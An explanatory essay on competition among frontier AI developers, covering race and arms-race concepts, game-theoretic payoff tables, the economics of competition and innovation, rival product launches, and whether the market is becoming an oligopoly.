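# Competition among frontier AI developers: market structure, oligopoly and arms races

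## What are frontier AI developers competing for, and what counts as a race?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few organisations can afford to do this, and in late 2026 most of those that can are companies in the United States or China. They sell similar products to the same customers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and need the same kinds of chips. Their governments also treat AI as a source of national power. Economists, lawyers and security scholars who write about this rivalry use the word "race" for several different things.

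### The companies and what they want

Five American companies stand out: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2026, five months after merging with the rocket maker SpaceX, xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). All five companies and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. The economist Li Gan examines this gap with a formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

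The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Zhipu AI with GLM, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek. They have released many models with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change the models. The best American models are mostly proprietary, and customers use them over the internet without getting a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the lag is not limited to Chinese developers. Gaps of this size worry the leaders, and in July *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) had already reported analysts' view that an earlier Kimi model could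 narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

AI developers compete most visibly for customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but cautioned that the lead could be fleeting. The caution had some basis. Anthropic struggled in the third quarter as its models compared less well with its rivals', according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

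A developer needs researchers, chips and data centres to serve customers, and it pays for them with investors' money as well as sales. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing capacity, by Mowshowitz's count. Developers are hurrying to list on the stock market because the first to raise money from public investors would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips and talent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic filed publicly in October, with OpenAI likely to follow in 2027, as Parekh noted in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026). Anthropic also pays SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Claude, $15 billion a year for computing capacity under a deal that runs through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*.

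Governments influence the competition as both buyers and regulators. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Governments can also support developers by regulating them lightly. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American policymakers routinely invoke competition with China when they oppose stricter rules at home.

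The largest reward is still hypothetical. Developers expect AI systems to do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems, which would make progress self-reinforcing. In Mowshowitz's reading, "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Economists use the word "prize" for what the winner of such a contest gains over the losers, whether profit, market leadership or military advantage. Nobody knows how large the prize is in this case. Morningstar found that SpaceX put its total market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93 percent of that to AI, but a company selling shares has an incentive to estimate high.

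### From chips to products

A chatbot comes at the end of a long supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia design specialised chips, and data centres house and power them. Developers own or rent this computing capacity, train a model on it, and build the model into a product.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides developers' work into stages. A developer first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, it runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Finally, it adds a chat window, web access, filters and other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the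 system built around several models. A company can also sell products without training a model, by building on another company's.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, costs little per use, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale. A seller with many customers can therefore spread the initial expense more thinly. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of a paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, treats this as a force toward market concentration. The summary describes the market of October 2024, though, and the pattern has shifted somewhat since. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer when they are used, which makes inference more expensive.

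Training and inference also use the same chips. Gan expresses this constraint as i + x + s = 1, where i is the share of a developer's computing power that serves customers, x is the share for research on more capable models, and s is the share for safety research. A developer that raises x must lower i or s, and lowering i reduces revenue immediately. In Gan's full-speed scenario, x is 0.50 and s is 0.05, which leaves 0.45 for customers. These shares are assumptions and don't describe any actual company, but actual developers do face the constraint.

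### Why two firms may both rush

Market structure means how many firms sell in a market, how large each is, and how easily new ones can enter. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. Anthropic already reasons this way about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its work on new capabilities unless the rest of the industry does too.

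An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two firms, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion. Each can develop carefully or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one rushes, it arrives first and takes $80 billion, leaving $20 billion for the other. But each rush also adds a risk of a serious accident, and that risk has an expected cost of $20 billion to each firm, no matter which one rushed. The table shows what each firm ends up with, in billions of dollars.

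| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A rushes** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 60 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets nothing by being careful and 10 by rushing. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 10 when each could have had 50. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms would gain if both switched to being careful, but each would have to trust the other to stay careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the AI industry in these terms, with all the companies investing less in safety than they would prefer and their relative positions hardly changing.

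Two forces drive the result. One is the contest itself, which moves $30 billion from the slower firm to the faster one. The other is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the actor ignores. Each rush does $40 billion of expected damage to the two firms together, but the firm that rushes counts only its own half. With these numbers, removing either force would eliminate the incentive to rush. If speed won no extra customers, a firm that rushed would lose $20 billion and gain nothing. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would spend $40 billion to gain $30 billion. Gan separates the same two forces in the AI case, where each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

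The trap disappears if rivals fear an accident enough. If the expected damage rose from $20 billion to $35 billion per firm, a firm that rushed would lose $35 billion to gain $30 billion, so each would be careful even without an agreement.

The table also omits the effects on everyone except the two firms. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. A company that cares only about profit has no reason to count harm that it could never be made to pay for. On paper, Anthropic has a wider duty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other aims, including the long-term benefit of humanity. That duty might make one firm more careful, but it doesn't change the payoff of 60 that a less scrupulous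 rival can earn by rushing alone.

### Three things that people call a race

In the strict sense, a race is a contest whose reward depends on finishing before rivals. Much of the competition in AI fits this definition only loosely.

Ordinary product competition requires only that customers can switch and that rewards follow price and quality from month to month. A company that comes second loses some sales but can try again. Much of the AI market looks like this. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that developers trade places on performance rankings every month, and that users care about cost, response time and reliability as well as intelligence. In October 2024, according to INET, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Open-weight models now add to the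 competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and report a growing fear that models will become a commodity.

For competition between firms to be a winner-takes-most race, the order in which they finish must also decide who gets most of the reward, and the lead must last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that a race also needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Selling subscriptions has no such goal, but automating AI research might provide one. In Gan's model, the race begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.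 INET describes how a leader could pull far ahead along the way by using its best system to build the next one.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They argue that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that the ultimate bottlenecks are probably hardware and electricity, where American developers may have no advantage. Knowledge also spreads between developers. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked, but DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. Arbel and Tokson make an exception for the most advanced chip-making machinery, where leads have lasted for decades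 because they depend on industrial capacity and tacit skill. If they are right, a lasting lead is more likely in chip-making than in AI models.

How much a short lead matters depends on how fast AI capabilities are improving. In a market for subscriptions, Raschka's 93-day gap is a nuisance for the follower. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the gain in capability comes in the last three. A developer 93 days behind would have made only about half of that gain when the leader finished. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and may be badly wrong. But someone who expects anything like that scenario will see an emergency in the same gap that looks like normal competition to Arbel and Tokson.

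In an arms race, states build up their arms in response to each other. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, the term became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building warships against one another, and returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons. Two companies competing for the same customers are not in an arms race, even if one is American and the other Chinese. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that even military competition in AI did not meet the traditional definition, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

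American officials have since embraced the label. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House declares a race for "global dominance", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", as Arbel and Tokson document. These statements show how one government thinks, but not whether China builds because America does, which the definition also requires.

*Against racing to AGI* counts an actor as racing if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI faster than others, so governments can race toward a prize that does not exist. Whether racing makes sense depends largely on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Without one, the losers can catch up. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race creates danger anyway, through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps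 that one state takes for its own defence make another less safe and provoke a response.

### Two claims about rivalry

People who study this competition disagree about whether more of it would be good. INET's case for more competition is roughly that a diverse set of AI providers could drive innovation, spread the benefits widely and keep any single company in check.

The opposing claim is that rivalry concentrates the market, leads developers to neglect safety, and escalates tensions between states. INET partly supports this claim too, since the rising cost of training could leave only a few companies able to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would draw money away from safety research. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial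 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) says the contest between the United States and China will probably intensify as AGI comes closer. The worst case is war. Arbel and Tokson describe a state that believes its rival is about to deploy a superweapon and decides that striking first offers better odds than waiting.

Parts of both claims could be true, since fierce price competition today is compatible with a market of two or three sellers later. But the policies that follow from them conflict, because splitting up a dominant developer adds a competitor to the race, while letting competitors agree to slow down resembles allowing a cartel. The optimistic case also relies on a link between rivalry and progress that holds only under some conditions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites work by the economist Philippe Aghion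 and colleagues in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

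## Does competition make innovation faster?

The argument behind that curve predates the data. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with some protection from rivals produced most technical progress. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a protected firm has little reason to replace a product it already profits from. Economists since then have mostly worked out when each of them is right, which depends on details such as how easily rivals can copy an invention and how far behind they are.

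### What an incumbent stands to gain

In the textbook model of competition, many small firms sell identical goods at the lowest possible price. Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that this model leaves out the competition that matters, which comes from new products and methods. These can put a firm out of business, while a rival's lower price only reduces its profit. Schumpeter called this process creative destruction. Because market conditions keep changing, a firm that invests for the long run needs some protection, such as a patent, a secret or a long contract. Without any protection, nobody would pay to develop a new product, since anyone could copy it on its first day.

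Schumpeter also thought large firms had better methods and more money. One example was the Aluminum Company of America, which was a single seller for decades. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its metal fell to about 12 percent of the starting level, while output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. So a single seller can improve quickly. Schumpeter complained that the company's critics simply assumed several sellers would have improved faster, but the figures don't prove that they wouldn't have.

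Even a firm with no rivals is under competitive pressure if another firm might enter its market, because the threat, in Schumpeter's words, "disciplines before it attacks". Economists now call such a market contestable. Schumpeter was not arguing that firms should be protected from competition.

Arrow compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would gain from the same invention. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the theory and evidence, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn with the invention minus the profit it would earn without it. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year and a better product would raise that to 100. The monopolist gains 40, while a newcomer that earns nothing today and could take over the whole market gains 100. The newcomer would therefore pay for research that the monopolist would turn down. Economists call this the replacement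 effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

The result rests on the strong assumptions that the inventor has a permanent and exclusive right to the invention and that nobody competes with the monopolist to find it. It also holds more reliably for cheaper production methods than for new products. A monopolist with an old and a new product can charge eager customers more for the new one and sell the old one to everybody else, while a newcomer has only the new one to sell.

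AT&T's monopoly helped it invent things but slowed their path to customers, so Schumpeter and Arrow can both be right about the same company. Corrigan (2025) recounts the history of AT&T's Bell Labs in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The monopoly on long-distance calls paid for the laboratory, whose work led to semiconductors, lasers and solar cells. But AT&T kept some inventions off the market, including the answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its telephone business. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent.

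In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption that nobody else could compete for the invention. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 as the only seller. If an entrant patents a rival product, prices will fall and each firm will earn 30. The entrant would pay up to 30 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 70 (100 minus 30) to keep the entrant out, so it wins the patent and remains a monopolist.

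Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that an entrant that wins the patent can sell it to the incumbent, who values it at 70. If the entrant expects to get close to that price, it will bid close to 70 as well. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that the bigger spender may not win, since research is uncertain. When a challenger may well fail, the incumbent will probably keep its old profit even if it does nothing, and the replacement effect returns. In Reinganum's model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. The incumbent can still invest more than the challenger if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports that in plausible examples of this kind, the incumbent invests more than twice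 as much.

In AI, the replacement effect should be weak for a company whose only asset is the current best model. A competitor will make that model obsolete within months anyway, so waiting would protect little of the company's existing profit. The effect should be much stronger for a company with a main business that AI might displace, such as web search.

### Level rivals and laggards

Most industries fall between a monopoly and a market with many competitors. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an industry with two firms whose technologies are either level or one step apart. When they are one step apart, the leader earns a profit of π and the laggard earns nothing. When they are level, each earns between zero and half of π, depending on how far they avoid undercutting each other, with half of π the result of full collusion.

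Tougher competition reduces the profits of firms that are level with each other, but not the profit of a leader. Level firms therefore have more to gain from getting ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. A laggard has less to gain from catching up, because it would then face a price war. They call this the Schumpeterian effect.

Let Δ be what a level firm gains by pulling ahead, as a share of π, which ranges from 0.5 with full collusion to 1 with none. Let h be the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, at no cost. Each level firm then innovates at the rate n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, which rises with Δ. A laggard's own research adds √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n to its catch-up rate, and this amount falls as n rises. The table uses invented values, π = 0.64 and h = 0.4.

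| | Full collusion (Δ = 0.5) | Some collusion (Δ = 0.75) | No collusion (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation rate of each level firm | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Innovation rate of a laggard, beyond copying | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| Total rate of advance, copying included | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.917 |

The curve's shape comes from the third row. When level firms try harder, one of them pulls ahead sooner, and a discouraged laggard takes longer to catch up. As competition grows, the industry therefore spends more time with one firm ahead, which is when competition slows innovation. With these values, the curve rises only 4 percent and then falls by less than 1 percent. Other values give a line that only rises or only falls, so the theory is compatible with almost any result.

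Aghion and colleagues found a clearer hump in data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994, in 17 industries. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and took thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting peaked where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales, close to the median. Causation could run the other way, since an inventive firm may drive out its competitors. They therefore looked at changes in competition that came from politics, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and the hump remained. It became statistically insignificant when they used R&D spending instead of patents, though far fewer companies had reported that spending.

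Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the inverted U. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalyzed the same dataset, which counts patents from the US patent office, and found a break at about the time the United States created a new appeals court for patent cases in 1982. Once the analysis allowed for the break, the inverted U no longer held. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, ran a similar test on American manufacturers and found that innovation fell mildly as competition rose. The statistician Gelman, in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, recovered the inverted U but doubted that trends in patents measure innovation well. That doubt seems even more serious for AI, where developers compete mainly with secret methods and computing power.

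The two effects are probably a better guide to AI than the curve is. Raschka's 93-day gap suggests that the leading developers are close to level, which is where competition speeds up innovation in the model. But the model also assumes that the leader does no research, because the laggard would automatically copy its previous technology and stay exactly one step behind. This is clearly wrong for AI, where leading developers are copied a lot and keep investing anyway, perhaps because a lead of a few months is worth having or because they expect a much bigger reward later.

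### How rivals race for a discovery

Another family of models treats innovation as a race with one prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which adds a shared risk of disaster to a model of AI competition, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace these models to Glenn Loury (1979) and to Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980). In those early models, each firm decides once how much to invest, and that investment determines its chance of discovery at any moment.

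In a hypothetical race, a discovery is worth $100 billion to the firm that makes it first. Each firm pays $10 billion to enter and then has a steady 10 percent rate of success per year, so a firm on its own would wait ten years on average. With n firms, the average wait is 10/n years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the prize's expected value today is $100 billion × n/(n + 1), which rises with n because the discovery tends to come sooner.

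| Firms | Average wait (years) | Value of the prize today ($bn) | Total spending ($bn) | Net gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 67 | 20 | 47 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Each additional firm brings the discovery forward, but by less than the one before. The net gain is largest with two firms. Yet firms keep entering until there are nine, at which point no net gain is left, because each entrant counts its whole chance of winning the prize and ignores that most of that chance is taken from other firms.

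That verdict depends on the prize being equal to the discovery's value to society. Gilbert notes that most studies find society gains more from research than the firm that pays for it does. If the discovery in the example were worth $1 trillion to society and the winner collected $100 billion, nine firms would be the right number. Whether developers in an AI race spend too much therefore depends on the ratio of the discovery's social value to the winner's prize, which nobody knows, and on any harm that a faster race might do.

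The early models differ on how each firm responds to more rivals. In Loury's model, firms pay for research up front. A new rival lowers every firm's chance of winning, so each invests less, although the discovery still comes sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. More rivals lower the expected payoff from staying in the race, so each firm spends more to finish it sooner. AI developers do some of both, since data centres resemble an up-front payment while salaries and electricity are running costs.

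Neither version lets a firm see its rivals' progress, which Christopher Harris, John Vickers, Drew Fudenberg and others added in the 1980s. In the most extreme case, a firm is certain to make the discovery once its total research reaches a fixed amount. The leader can then match whatever the follower does and still finish first, so the follower quits and the leader continues at the pace it would choose if alone. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only has to block its rival's wind. Competition between firms of very different strength may therefore not speed up innovation at all.

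Uncertainty keeps lagging firms in the race, because a lucky breakthrough can put one ahead of the leader. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert describes, a firm with a large stock of past research sometimes relies on it and reduces its effort while its rival works harder to catch up.

Some trailing AI developers have quit, and others have caught up. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build frontier models, then largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. Because rivals can copy an advance this quickly, a leader would be unwise to assume that they will give up.

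### Intel without AMD

For many years, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) were the only companies that mattered in processors for personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon asked what would have happened without AMD. They built a model in which both firms set prices and research budgets while computer owners decide when to upgrade. They fitted it to industry data from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again with AMD removed.

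Without competition from AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster, but consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year because Intel would have charged much more.

Part of the explanation is that processors last a long time. Someone who already owns a working computer does not need another, so even a monopolist must offer something better to make new sales. Intel was in effect competing with the chips it had already sold, and without AMD it would have kept more of the profit from each improvement. Most AI customers pay by the month or per use, so a monopolist in AI could keep collecting fees without improving anything. This suggests that removing a rival would harm innovation more in AI than in processors. Open-weight models are an exception, because people who have downloaded one can keep using it and will need a reason to pay for something else.

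Results like these have persuaded some regulators that competition has no predictable effect on innovation. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission declined to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on a particular treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Its chairman argued that neither theory nor evidence had established a general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks this goes too far. A firm innovates when a better product would win it profitable sales and it can keep enough of the reward, and a merger between the only two firms in a field removes the first condition. Shapiro would therefore presume that such a merger slows innovation unless the companies can show otherwise, for example because each holds something the other's research needs. On this view Arrow and Schumpeter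 hardly conflict, because firms need both rivals to beat before they innovate and some protection from imitators afterwards.

### What happened after rival AI launches

Two applications of this economics to AI favour more competition. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a few established companies to control the computing power and data that newcomers need, and expect this to harm innovation. Corrigan worries that American developers, who have spent years building ever larger language models, may miss a better idea because they all pursue the same approach. Both arguments are based on other industries, not on measurements of how rivalry has affected the pace of AI. The closest thing to direct evidence is how developers reacted when a competitor surprised them.

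ChatGPT is the clearest case. Google researchers created the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. OpenAI, which had no search advertising to protect, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic had also been holding back a chatbot. Its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

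This looks like the replacement effect, overcome by competition from a newcomer. Google had the technology but also had a reason to hold it back, until ChatGPT forced it to respond. But the systems released in response already existed, so the episode is much better evidence that rivalry speeds up releases than that it speeds up research.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, which suggests that R1 hardly changed the date.

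Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and this time Altman declared a code red, telling staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the release was originally planned for later in the month, so Gemini 3 may have brought it forward by up to three weeks, though OpenAI said that work on the model had begun long before. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies already had a finished product and chose when to release it.

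Competition's effect on spending is harder to judge. Two weeks after R1's release, Google's parent Alphabet said it would raise capital spending from about $52 billion in 2024 to about $75 billion in 2025. Fear of rivals may have contributed, but so may growing demand, since much of the equipment this money buys serves customers. Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI research alone.

The developers' own statements are more direct evidence. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Executives who would slow down if everyone did are in effect saying that their rivals make them go faster. They are not neutral, since critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the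 leading companies. Still, it would be surprising if they were all wrong about what drives their own decisions.

Rivalry has also changed what developers publish. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training method from its technical report in March 2023, and gave the "competitive landscape" as one reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some research papers on generative AI by six months. Secrecy lets a company keep more of the reward from an invention, which gives it more reason to invent. But it also makes competitors repeat work that a paper would have spared them. OpenAI, for example, could build ChatGPT partly because Google had published the transformer architecture.

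Competition can also encourage openness. DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper on how it trained the model, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Azoulay and colleagues had foreseen such releases, noting that Meta might give models away to attract talent and weaken other incumbents. Leading companies have a reason to hide their methods, but others may gain more from sharing their work. The net effect could be to speed up research or to slow it down.

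### The missing comparison

Goettler and Gordon could remove AMD from their model because they had twelve years of prices, sales and quality measurements for a product that changed in fairly regular ways. Nobody has comparable records for AI. There is also only one AI industry to study, and in it chips improved, investment grew, researchers found better training methods and competitors multiplied, all at the same time. Any of these could explain faster progress, and they also reinforce one another, since impressive results attract both money and rivals.

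Aghion and colleagues addressed this problem by using political decisions that changed competition in some industries but not others. The closest equivalent in AI is the American restrictions on chip exports to China, but these reduce Chinese developers' computing power as well as changing competition, so a study could not easily separate the two effects.

Release dates are also a poor measure of progress. Fudenberg and Koh stress the gap between the models that companies sell and the more capable ones they keep internal. A company under pressure might narrow that gap without speeding up its research. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 180 days, and a rival's launch makes it release one of them 20 days early. If the next model still arrives on its original date, customers got one product sooner but research did not speed up. If research had sped up, every later model would arrive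 early too.

How much competition speeds up innovation also depends on what the present rivalry is compared with. A single company with Google's search business to protect in 2022 might have kept chatbots in the laboratory for years. A single company with no such business, or a government project with a military aim, might have moved quickly without rivals. Two developers might be almost as fast as six. In the patent-race example, adding a second firm saves five years, while adding a third saves less than two years more.

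Competition has clearly led developers to release products sooner, by weeks in the case of GPT-5.2 and perhaps by much more in the case of Google's chatbot. It has probably also sped up the underlying research, given what the developers say and how close together they are, but nobody has measured by how much. Developers' records of when they began training each model, and of their research budgets before and after a rival's launch, would narrow the uncertainty by showing whether the rival changed the research or only the announcement.

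## Is frontier AI becoming an oligopoly?

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of all spending on generative AI, including spending on Microsoft products that ran on them, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). By April 2026, eight developers each offered a model that was the best available at its price, up from two about three years earlier. The OECD reports this count in its 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, but still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic".

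Frontier AI is an oligopoly, with eight sellers that watch each other's releases. It is less clear whether their number will fall and whether newcomers can still enter the market. The answers differ for chips, the data centres that rent them out, and models.

### What it costs to stay in the market

The high initial cost of building a model favours sellers with many customers. Korinek and Vipra also identify a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each kind of use.

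Suppose a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop and $1 per unit of work to run, and customers buy 10 billion units a year in total, split equally among the firms.

| Firms | Units sold by each (bn) | Development cost per unit | Average cost per unit | Total cost of all firms ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1 | $2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.3 | $3 | $4 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | $10 | $11 | 110 |

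A single firm has the lowest costs but no reason to pass the savings on. If customers will pay up to $5 per unit, it can charge $5 and keep $3 as profit. Four firms can just cover their costs at that price, while a fifth would raise everyone's average cost to $6.

If the development cost triples to $30 billion and demand stays the same, only one firm can survive. If demand triples too, the market can support four again. So the number of developers depends on whether costs or demand grow faster, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought either could.

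So far demand has kept up, at least for the two leaders. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You and Lynette Bye estimate that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled. At the end of November it was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A longer pause would make the market look more like the example in which only costs triple.

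Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The whole generative AI market is worth nearly $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, so five companies spending at that rate would use up all its revenue. This is a crude limit, because some of the computing serves customers and a smaller company would need less of it. Still, it suggests the market has room for a handful of developers on Anthropic's scale, not dozens.

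The cost of training a single model is much less certain. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. An earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), put the total at $630 million, about three-quarters of it for computing. Spending on computing for leading models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If that rate had continued from the lower estimate, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026, but no developer has confirmed such a figure.

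Training computation is somewhat better documented. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, but about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a slower rate. If both rates held, a leading training run would need a larger share of the world's new chips every year, and fewer companies could afford one.

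Large developers have other cost advantages. The same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the training cost over many kinds of customer, which economists call an economy of scope. A company that sells only a coding model must recover the full training cost from programmers. Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of chips and capable colleagues, so newcomers must pay more to hire them. Companies such as Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms while blocking competitors from collecting it.

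### How one developer could pull away

Korinek and Vipra's first concern is that the market could tip, meaning one company or a very small group would take nearly all of it. Many online platform markets tipped in the 2000s. Several companies lost money for years hoping to dominate, and after most gave up, the survivors earned monopoly profits.

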